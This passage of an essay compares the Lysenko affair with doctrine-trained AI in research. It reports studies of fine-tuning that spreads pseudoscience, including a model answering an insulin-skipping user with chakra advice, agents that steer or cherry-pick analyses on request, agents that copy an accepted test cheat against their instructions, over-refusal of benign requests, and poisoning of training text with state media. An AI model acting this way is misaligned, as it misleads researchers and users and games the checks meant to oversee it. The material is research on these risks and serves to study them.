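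The trained models shifted politically right or left on criminal justice, the environment and many other subjects absent from the training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left. Their answers about physical directions also changed. The model with free-market training chose options such as "right" and "clockwise" 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the left-trained model and 47% for the original. Scores on a standard set of school arithmetic problems stayed within one point of the original, so an ordinary capability test would not have detected these shifts.

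Graham and colleagues think the model infers what kind of person would write such answers and then answers everything as that person, but they did not test this directly. Other language models judged most of the answers, but multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge, showed the same pattern. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma-3, with average shifts of 0.04 and 0.09. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data removed most of the rightward shift and about half of the leftward one.

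They ran a second experiment that more closely resembles teaching a false scientific doctrine. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about food safety, with answers in three styles: accurate, accurate but in the soothing language of a wellness magazine, and pseudoscientific. A judge then scored answers on other subjects from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

| Subject | Before training | Accurate answers | Accurate, wellness style | Pseudoscience |
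|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| History | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Gardening | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Neutral control questions | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The model's score for correcting users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.10 after the pseudoscientific training. When a user reported skipping insulin because blocked chakras cause diabetes, the model talked about clearing the user's energy pathways. Its arithmetic score also fell, by 16 points. After the training in a wellness style, the model kept its arithmetic ability, but its score for correcting delusions still fell to 0.58, even though every fact in the training data was correct.

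The control questions were meant to be neutral, so their scores should have stayed about the same, but those scores also rose sharply. The judge was probably reacting to a mystical tone as well as to false beliefs. The table therefore overstates how far the false beliefs spread, but the judge's reaction to tone does not explain the insulin answer or the arithmetic.

Training on false science may not always make a model worse at arithmetic. Sutradhar and Roger implanted false claims, some of them scientific, in models and saw no such loss. The difference may be that their documents presented the false claim in an ordinary expert voice, while training on the food-safety answers rewarded a whole way of reasoning in which energy and purity explain everything. Nobody has compared the two methods directly. If this explanation is right, Lysenko's style of argument, which treated statistics and controlled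 trials as suspect, would harm a model more than any one of his claims about wheat.

### Political words in computer code

The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that politically sensitive words made the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write less secure software. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes a test of 50 programming tasks, each with 121 different settings of the surrounding text, with five runs of every combination, for a total of 30,250 runs. According to The Hacker News (2025), the code had serious flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no such words, and in 27.2% when it described the user's business as an industrial control system in Tibet. This is a 43% increase, slightly less than the "almost 50%" usually cited.

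The evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. Each setting had 250 runs, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs. If the true rate were 19%, we would expect about 48, with a typical chance error of about 6, so 68 is more than three such errors too high. But if CrowdStrike also measured its baseline on only 250 runs, the baseline has its own chance error, and the gap shrinks to a little over two errors. Among some 120 settings, one or two gaps of that size would appear by chance. Chance gaps would not favor politically sensitive words, though, and CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* lists significant drops in quality for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all irrelevant to the tasks.

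CrowdStrike guesses that training the model to favour the party taught it to associate these words with something bad, and that the association carried over into the code it writes. CrowdStrike could not see how DeepSeek trained the model, and it sells security products. No developer would want this result, so if political training caused it, it was an accident. Lawfare connects CrowdStrike's explanation with experiments in which narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, and notes the company's warning that other models may have trigger words too.

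### What this means for natural science

Most of these experiments concern politics and recent history, where a model has read conflicting accounts and may have seen little text on some questions. Its knowledge of established science is harder to change. Millions of pages describe genes, chromosomes and hybrid maize consistently, so training on a few thousand documents in favour of Michurinist biology would probably produce an unstable belief, as it did with the false law of gravity. Training at the end of development would more likely teach the model to withhold what it knows about genetics than to disbelieve it. A developer could change the model's knowledge much more by filtering the pre-training text, but would have to remove genetics from texts on medicine, agriculture and history as well.

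Slocum and colleagues note that they implanted single claims, not a system of connected ones. A theory of heredity has consequences for plant breeding, inherited disease and the use of DNA in court. A model could run into the contradiction in any of these areas, but a determined developer could also write documents to cover each one. Which effect would be stronger is unknown.

A model may have nothing to check a narrow claim against. Lysenko's report that vernalization raised yields on certain farms in certain years contradicted no textbook, and a model would have had no other source on those farms. The implanted beliefs that were hardest to detect were also plausible claims about particular recent events. Last year's trial results are similarly narrow and recent, and a scientist is more likely to need a model's help with them than with Mendel's laws.

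## Can AI analysts be steered to a wanted result?

New results usually come from analysing data, and there is rarely only one sensible way to do that. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state. The International Social Survey Programme has asked people in dozens of countries about six government duties, such as providing jobs, housing and health care. She can use any one of the six answers or average them all. She can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (the net number who arrive in a year). She can include every country or only rich democracies, and every survey year or only recent ones. She can compare countries with each other, or each country with its own past.

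These choices alone give 7 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 112 combinations. Each full set of choices about data, variables and statistical model is an analysis path, and a competent researcher could defend most of these paths. If there is no real effect, each path has a 5% chance of reaching the usual threshold for significance. Someone who tried 20 independent paths would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false finding. Paths through one dataset overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

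Experienced researchers do make different analytical choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In another study, 73 teams worked on the immigration question, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

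### Opposed beliefs, opposite findings

Studies like these take months and dozens of teams. In July 2026, Miao, Pritchard and Zou, in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, replaced the teams with AI agents, which let them control what each analyst believed. They chose four questions on which published research disagrees:

- whether immigration affects support for welfare
- whether coffee affects health
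- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health
- whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight

For each question they wrote two opposed beliefs, each a short paragraph in the agent's system prompt. One described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other described a scientist who wanted looser laws and thought immigration might even increase that support. Both ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result. Each analysis then went through the same steps:

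1. The agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model) fitted ten statistical models to the data.
2. It looked at the results, decided what to change and fitted ten more, for ten rounds in all.
3. It chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.
4. Another agent checked the code and repaired faulty error estimates.
5. A model from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed or failed the finished analysis.

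With 20 agents for each belief, there were 160 analyses. The two groups reached different conclusions on all four questions. Agents with the anti-immigration prompt tended to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those with the pro-immigration prompt tended to find that it increases it. For a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, their estimates of the change in support differed by an average of 0.020, or two percentage points. The pro-coffee agents found larger benefits than the anti-coffee ones. On social media and gut bacteria, agents prompted as believers found larger effects than agents prompted as sceptics.

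Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real relation between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The two groups still disagreed in the expected direction. The gap fell to 0.008, but chance would produce one that large only about once in a million times. So at least part of the disagreement came from the agents' choices, not from the data. The gap also appeared with OpenAI's Codex agent, and when the researchers told every agent which outcome and which measure of immigration to use.

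Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so all 160 cost roughly $270. Instead of leaving a bad harvest unreported, as a Soviet farm manager could, an agent can keep reanalysing the same harvest data until the result looks good.

### Exploration, then selection

In the first round the two groups got almost identical results. The gap widened in later rounds, as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next.

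The choice of immigration measure mattered most. After adjustment for the other choices, models that used stocks had about a ninth of the odds of showing a positive effect, and models that used flows had about five times the odds. Nobody told the agents about this difference, but the odds of choosing flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

In the logs, two agents with opposed beliefs ran a simple model and got nearly the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to compare each country with itself instead. Its objection was sound, but an agent that looks for flaws only in the answers it dislikes will drift towards the answer it prefers, even if every flaw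 it finds is real.

Selection then widened the gap. Each agent chose as its main finding a model that agreed with its assigned belief more closely than the average model from its last round did. Both stages contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

The steering went beyond a single paragraph. Every round began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question", so each agent received ten reminders of its belief. The prompts also told agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible.

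### What reviewers could see

Of the 160 analyses, 137 (86%) passed the AI review. Miao and colleagues also gave 40 of them to people with PhD-level training in statistics, with three reviewers per analysis, without saying that AI had produced them. A majority of the reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%). For each question, the analyses on the two sides failed the AI review at rates that did not differ significantly.

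The reviewers read a summary about as detailed as a paper's methods section and judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis. They did not see the other 99 models. A pass therefore shows that the chosen analysis looked ordinary, which is what someone selecting results would want.

The AI reviewer's 86% pass rate is also weaker evidence of quality than it appears. The AI agreed with the human majority on 70% of the sample, but a reviewer who passed 86% of analyses at random would agree about as often with a majority that passed 78% (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 0.70). If the AI passed the sample at its usual rate, it was no better than chance at identifying the analyses that the experts distrusted. The experts also often disagreed with each other.

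Reviewers who see the whole process do better. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and had an AI auditor read the full record of each run. Their prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging a search for results that supported it. The auditor rejected 21–23% of runs when the prompt was neutral or only stated an opinion, and 53–57% when it encouraged a search for supportive results. Even so, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most insistent prompts by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit narrowed this difference but did not remove it.

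### A belief or a request?

Bertran and colleagues also found that calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found even less effect in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, which used the same immigration survey and newer models. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. When the prompt described a researcher who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the two agents' average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007.

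They then explicitly asked the agents to select the results that best fitted this hypothesis. Claude Code had concluded that the data supported it in 2 of 20 ordinary runs, and now did so in 18 of 20. Codex went only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed little, with the share of significantly negative ones rising from 19% to 26%, so someone who checked only the estimates would have found little wrong. The main change was in how it reached its conclusion. In about half of its ordinary runs, its plan had specified what would count as support, for example significantly negative estimates for four of the six outcomes. After the request, 12 of the 20 plans contained no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

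Several differences could explain why a stated belief influenced the agents more in Miao and colleagues' study than in Alizadeh and colleagues' study. Miao and colleagues reminded their agents of the belief repeatedly and required them to try 100 models and put forward exactly one. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once and let the agent summarize all its results. Newer models may also be harder to sway. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so the cause is unknown. A belief mentioned once seems to have a weak influence, while a direct request can have a very strong influence on some models.

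Unlike these experiments, *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) could show which answer was right, because it used simulated data. The data covered prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. Prices at the merged hospitals rose in three of six departments, for an average increase of about 4.2% across all six by the end of the period. The study gave the data to 14 models with one of three requests: to determine whether merged hospitals raise prices, to show that they do, or to show that they don't. The models that were most accurate with the neutral request often shifted their estimates the most with the other two. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when asked to show no effect.

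Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model finds more defensible alternatives and infers the user's wishes better, so it has more ways to comply. This is plausible, but 14 models are too few to establish a general rule, and the newer GPT-5.5 in Codex hardly complied.

### The human gap in doubt

Miao and colleagues also report that their agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposed views on immigration. They divided the agents' gap of 0.020 by a human gap of 0.028. The human figure comes from the 73-team study, whose organisers asked the researchers before the analysis whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

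*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyzed 1,253 estimates from 71 of those teams. The raw average was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size widened the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085. Five choices, including whether to use stocks or flows, explained 68% of the adjusted gap. Borjas and Breznau acknowledged that only nine teams were anti-immigration and that the gap is large only after the adjustment for discipline.

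The dispute is about that adjustment, which gives each mix of disciplines its own baseline. A team with a unique mix sets its own baseline and so contributes nothing to the estimate of bias. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, found that this effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. They call this a coding error, and when they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, they tried 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the original.

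In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the charge of a coding error "simply false" and stand by their conclusions. Another version of the reply adds that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and found none robust, and suggests that the critics may be biased themselves. They may be, but that wouldn't settle whether the four teams belong in the analysis.

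Borjas and Breznau had run their own check with 883 models, and 88% of them showed an effect at a looser threshold. Both sides analyzed the same 71 teams in many ways, and one side found the effect in almost every analysis while the other found it in almost none. Whether or not the coding was a mistake, a result that depends on four teams is too fragile to use as a benchmark.

The 72% has other problems. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare, not by their views on immigration law, and a researcher can favour open borders and still expect that effect. The correction by Auspurg and Brüderl therefore doesn't apply directly to the figure of 0.028, but it removes the main reason for calling that figure ideological. The two gaps may also be in different units, since Miao and colleagues read the human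 estimates as percentage points, while Alizadeh and colleagues report estimates from the same study in standard deviations. In statistical significance, the agents' gap was about nine times the human one, so the agents did not closely reproduce the human gap.

The claim that agents reproduce most of a known human bias should therefore be set aside. The gap between the agents doesn't depend on that claim, because Miao and colleagues assigned the agents' beliefs and kept everything else the same.

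### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a way to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, with the analysis fixed and the data varying by chance. The m-value (short for multiverse value) fixes the data and varies the analysis. It is the probability that another acceptable analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of a path drawn at random, then

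*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction. If researchers reported paths drawn at random, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues gave agents pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral prompts and had them record every model they tried. After review, 4,392 models remained, at a cost of about $100. They compared 897 estimates from the human teams with this collection. Of these estimates, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones.

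They read this as a sign of selective reporting, but it may also mean that people use methods that agents neglect. About a fifth of the human estimates used a type of model that the agents never tried. Alizadeh and colleagues compared their own agents with 20 of the human teams and found no exact match in about 857,000 pairs of models.

Suppose a ministry announces that a seed treatment raised yields, with an estimate 2.4 times its standard error (*Z* = 2.4). The p-value is about 0.016, which looks convincing. Independent agents then run 200 acceptable analyses of the same data, and only 4 give a *Z* of 2.4 or more. The m-value is 2 × 4/200 = 0.04, so the ministry's result is rare among acceptable analyses. A sceptic's result of *Z* = 0.1 is near the middle, with 90 of the 200 analyses at or above it, so its m-value is 2 × 90/200 = 0.90.

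Now suppose the agents come from a doctrine-trained model and favour paths that show the treatment working. Of their 200 paths, 60 give 2.4 or more and only 3 give 0.1 or less.

| Reported result | m-value with independent agents | m-value with doctrine-trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment works (*Z* = 2.4) | 2 × 4/200 = 0.04 | 2 × 60/200 = 0.60 |
| No clear effect (*Z* = 0.1) | 2 × 90/200 = 0.90 | 2 × 3/200 = 0.03 |

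The ministry's claim now looks typical, and the m-value flags the sceptic instead, because it measures distance from what the agents usually do, which may be far from the truth.

Miao and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing opposed beliefs. They also rebuilt the collection with Codex, and the two versions agreed on whether a human result fell above or below 0.05 in 93% of cases. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and Bertran and colleagues warn that they may share blind spots. Someone also has to decide which paths are acceptable, and Ganslmeier and Vlandas point out in *Reply to Auspurg* (2025) that researchers disagree about that too. An unusual analysis can also be the best one. In Allen and Peterson's simulated hospitals, the standard pooled methods gave an effect of about 2%. To find the full 4.2%, an analyst had to notice that only some departments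 raised prices, and that they did so gradually.

### When the belief comes from training

In all of these experiments the belief or request was in the prompt, where people can read it, publish it or take it out. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts along with their code and data. A user who suspects a slant can also run the agent again with the opposite belief in the prompt, for another $1.68. If a belief comes from training, there is no prompt text to disclose. A doctrine-trained model might also refuse to argue from a dissenting belief, or do it badly, which would make the second run a weaker check.

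Training also gives every copy of a model the same slant. Suppose 100 laboratories use agents whose results are each slanted by about 0.010, half the gap between the immigration agents, but in random directions. The slant in their average result would be only about 0.010/√100 = 0.001. If all 100 laboratories used the same doctrine-trained model, the average slant would stay at 0.010, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

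How strongly training would steer an analysis is unknown. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models often abandoned a false belief from a prompt when challenged but kept one from training. Fine-tuning can also spread a stance to subjects the training didn't cover. However, stating a belief without requesting a result had little effect in two of the three studies that tested it. Political fine-tuning may resemble a request more than a stated belief, because it rewards the model for the approved answer and so teaches it which result its developers want.

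Researchers could test this by fine-tuning agents on a doctrine and giving them shuffled data with a neutral prompt. Shuffling removes any real relation from the data, so any consistent lean towards the doctrine would have to come from the agents.

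## What goes wrong when doctrine-trained AI does much of the research?

No country yet leaves most of its research to doctrine-trained AI, so nobody has seen the whole process go wrong. Researchers have measured parts of it in experiments on models and in the scientific literature. The table lists seven possible failures with their nearest Soviet precedents. "Shown" means researchers have measured the failure in today's AI, "partly shown" means they have measured some step in its mechanism, and "conjecture" means the case rests mainly on argument and history.

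| Failure | Nearest Soviet precedent | Standing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a protected claim becomes cheap and plentiful | Farm managers' questionnaires on vernalization | Partly shown |
| Reviewers share the authors' blind spot | Students who learned only Michurinist biology | Partly shown |
| Doctrine spreads to nearby fields | A probability textbook stopped over its pages on Mendel | Partly shown |
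| Models avoid more than they were told to | Astronomers who left cosmology, though nobody had banned it | Shown for politics, conjecture for science |
| AI output enters the literature and trains later models | Critics of Wiener who relied on other critics | Partly shown |
| Nobody trains the experts who could dissent | A generation without genetics | Conjecture |
| Rulers are misled by their own systems | Stalin and the branching wheat | Conjecture |

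### Support by the thousand

Lysenko needed farm managers to fill in his questionnaires and assistants to write up the results. The immigration experiments showed that an AI agent will search a dataset for a welcome result for less than two dollars, so a ministry could buy 1,000 analyses in favour of a seed treatment for about $1,700. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, warns that organisations with a stake in a conclusion could mass-produce misleading material. The repetition would look like agreement, while careful rebuttals would take time. Critics can use AI too, but a doctrine-trained model would probably help them less readily than it would help the doctrine's supporters.

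Agents may also copy a bad argument once an authority has accepted it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

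Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat if the record labeled it as accepted. When Vaid added one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% still cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had accepted it. Even with an AI reviewer that approved only one cheat out of 172, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record.

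Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as permission. If so, this resembles August 1948, when a debate that Lysenko's arguments had not settled ended after he announced the Central Committee's approval. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which probably explains part of the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit also faded, as a fresh agent working from a cheater's notes cheated on a new problem hardly more often than usual. Every task was a programming problem, and nobody has run the same experiment with a politically welcome analysis of harvest data.

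### Ten institutes, one blind spot

Suppose a paper in favour of a protected claim contains an error, and ten institutes review it. Each has a 30% chance of catching the error, and one objection is enough to stop the paper. If the institutes work independently, the chance that all ten miss the error is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If all ten rely on one model, and every copy misses the same errors, the chance is 70%, the same as with a single review. If the developer has trained that model to overlook the error, the chance is 100%, however many institutes take part.

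Institutes that use different models would fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges, made from five small models with two styles of prompt each. The judges chose the better of two answers in 1,133 cases where the researchers already knew which was better. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. In general, *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

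*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which here is 3.5 instead of ten. Three leading models from different companies (a GPT, a Claude and a Grok) were far more accurate, but when they did err they tended to err together, with a correlation of 0.56.

To apply these figures to the institutes, we can assume that all ten catch or miss the error together in a fraction ρ of cases and work independently in the rest. The chance that all ten miss it is then ρ × 0.7 + (1 − ρ) × 0.7¹⁰.

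| How the ten institutes review | Chance that all ten miss the error |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% |
| With errors correlated at 0.21, like the small models | 17% |
| With errors correlated at 0.56, like the leading models | 40% |
| With one model | 70% |
| With one model trained not to see the error | 100% |

The 17% and 40% are rough, since choosing between two chatbot answers differs from reviewing a paper. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also points out that, in any measurement of this kind, two models will seem to share errors if some questions are hard, even if the models have nothing else in common. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation among leading models hardly changed on their main dataset.

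Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine models carried the information of roughly two independent votes, and that difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

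These shared errors are ordinary blind spots that did not come from doctrine and are probably due in part to similar training text. A political test that every public model must pass would add another blind spot, and it would be the same in all of them.

Reviewers of real papers now repeat each other's criticisms more often too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses labels that classify 21% of reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference as AI-generated. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) counted how many of the separate criticisms in each review another reviewer of the same paper had also raised. That share rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. But overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, and the detector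 also flags some human reviews that AI has only polished. A third reviewer still added 5.5 new criticisms on average, down from 6.1, so the loss so far is modest.

AI reviewers have other weaknesses that would help a doctrine. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that they missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI. But an AI judge rated the human reviews at 310 and those by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 2,490, on a scale like the one used for chess players.

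The Soviet precedent is weaker here than it looks. Many reviewers of Lysenko's work saw the errors, and eight speakers defended genetics in 1948. One objection was not enough to stop anything, so the assumption behind the 2.8%, that it would be, was far too generous to Soviet science. The inability to see the errors came later, among students who had never learned what the objections were.

### Into the next field

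Lysenko and his supporters attacked statistics because it could be used to test their claims about heredity. Protecting any claim creates the same pressure to interfere with neighbouring fields that could refute it. With AI, doctrine can also spread unintentionally, because fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on others, as the training on food-safety pseudoscience did.

A leaning can pass between models through data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes picked up the obsession. The researchers who discovered the effect saw it only when both models shared the same starting point, and the 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning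 method that trains a small set of added parameters. So the risk may be limited to certain kinds of training. A laboratory that used a doctrine-trained model to generate data for fine-tuning its own copy could still transfer the doctrine, even if the data contained no political sentences.

Public health research is also exposed to political doctrine, because it largely studies what governments did. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, about the Chinese government's past public health failings, it advised focusing on "the positive achievements and continuous improvements". A doctor preparing for an epidemic needs to know about the failings. For example, in early 2020 Chinese authorities reported no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, and they restricted health workers from sharing evidence that it did.

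### What nobody proposes

Models that refuse requests to criticise a government can also refuse requests to praise one. Liu and colleagues found that four Chinese models refused about 24% of English requests that only expressed support for a government, without organising anyone. The companies behind the models are probably being cautious because they fear a regulator.

A research agent can avoid a topic by never suggesting it, which works like a refusal but leaves no trace. AI already seems to narrow the choice of topics without any doctrine. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for original research ideas. They compared 219,655 ideas with human papers, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same research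 area, and 11% less for GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested. Mathematics was the only exception among 12 fields. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers that cited them did. But people sometimes cite a paper for a minor reason, so not all of the human papers' extra distance is exploration.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning, covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers that didn't. Other evidence is more favourable. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel research and more citations, depending on how researchers use it. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found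 that AI makes people's ideas only slightly more alike.

These effects are too small to ruin a science. Hao and colleagues' explanation is more worrying than their percentage, because they found that AI work concentrates where data is abundant. Governments decide which harvests, illnesses and deaths to count, and Soviet officials often did not collect awkward figures. An official who withholds a dataset can steer AI agents away from a subject without changing their training, and the gap will look like an ordinary lack of interest.

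### AI text in the literature and in later models

Yaroshevsky based his attack on cybernetics partly on an article by Agapov, who had not read Wiener's book. AI lets errors spread the same way, in much larger numbers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. After allowing for ordinary clerical errors, they estimated that 2025 papers in just four collections contained 146,932 invented references. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived peer review and editing. A reference is about the easiest thing in a paper to check, so a skewed analysis would probably survive at least as often.

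Text from governments already reaches models in a similar way. The audit of 37 countries, in which models praised less free countries more in those countries' own languages, comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The same study searched a public collection of training text and found more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but as many as 24% of those about political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 2 further on such text. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

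Llama 2 is an old model, but Messing, a co-author, found that newer models reproduce phrases from state media more often than the models in the study did. The share of web text that comes from state media is also far higher in some smaller languages. It is up to 17.8% in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

Training on AI output also removes variety, an effect called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2. There is a 73% chance that the first round permanently eliminates at least one number. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that developers can prevent or slow the collapse by keeping enough real data in every round of training.

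Keeping real data helps less against doctrine. Suppose 1,000 documents discuss a protected claim and 100 of them deny it. Each generation of models then adds 1,000 documents, all affirming it. A developer who trains only on the newest text loses the denials. A developer who keeps everything still has them, but after three generations their share has fallen from 10% to 2.5%. A model learns to expect a denial about as often as it reads one, so it will rarely produce any.

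Users can become part of the loop too. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a group of *N* − 1 people who each measure some quantity, with random errors, and also consult one AI that learns from all of them. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what that person told it earlier. Suppose the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Every trip round the loop then multiplies the double-counted confidence by

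(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Below 1, the echo fades and everyone approaches the truth. Above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so early errors dominate and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

This result requires people who never notice that the AI is repeating their own opinions, and people tend to give less weight to each opinion as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues also found that the variety of concepts in users' messages to ChatGPT dropped after OpenAI released some new versions, which fits their model, but in some cases variety increased over time. Fact-checking and abilities that an AI learns without copying people also work against the loop. With a protected claim, though, the loop can start without bad luck, because the developer supplies the error.

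### The people who could disagree

Soviet universities stopped teaching genetics in 1948, but the full effect took years to appear. Lysenko's theory kept its political protection for another 16 years. If scientists work for 40 years and retire at an even rate, a field that trains nobody for that long loses 40% of its experts and has no early-career scientists. Genetics recovered because enough older geneticists remained to teach it. AI could let such a gap last longer, because papers would keep appearing and nobody would urgently need the students who weren't being trained.

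*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that if people hand whole research tasks to AI, they will eventually stop producing experts who can judge its results. The evidence is thin. Hao and colleagues found that research teams using AI had 31% fewer junior scientists, but the juniors who used AI began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

In the best-known case, after clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to the study: it covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of skill did not fall significantly.

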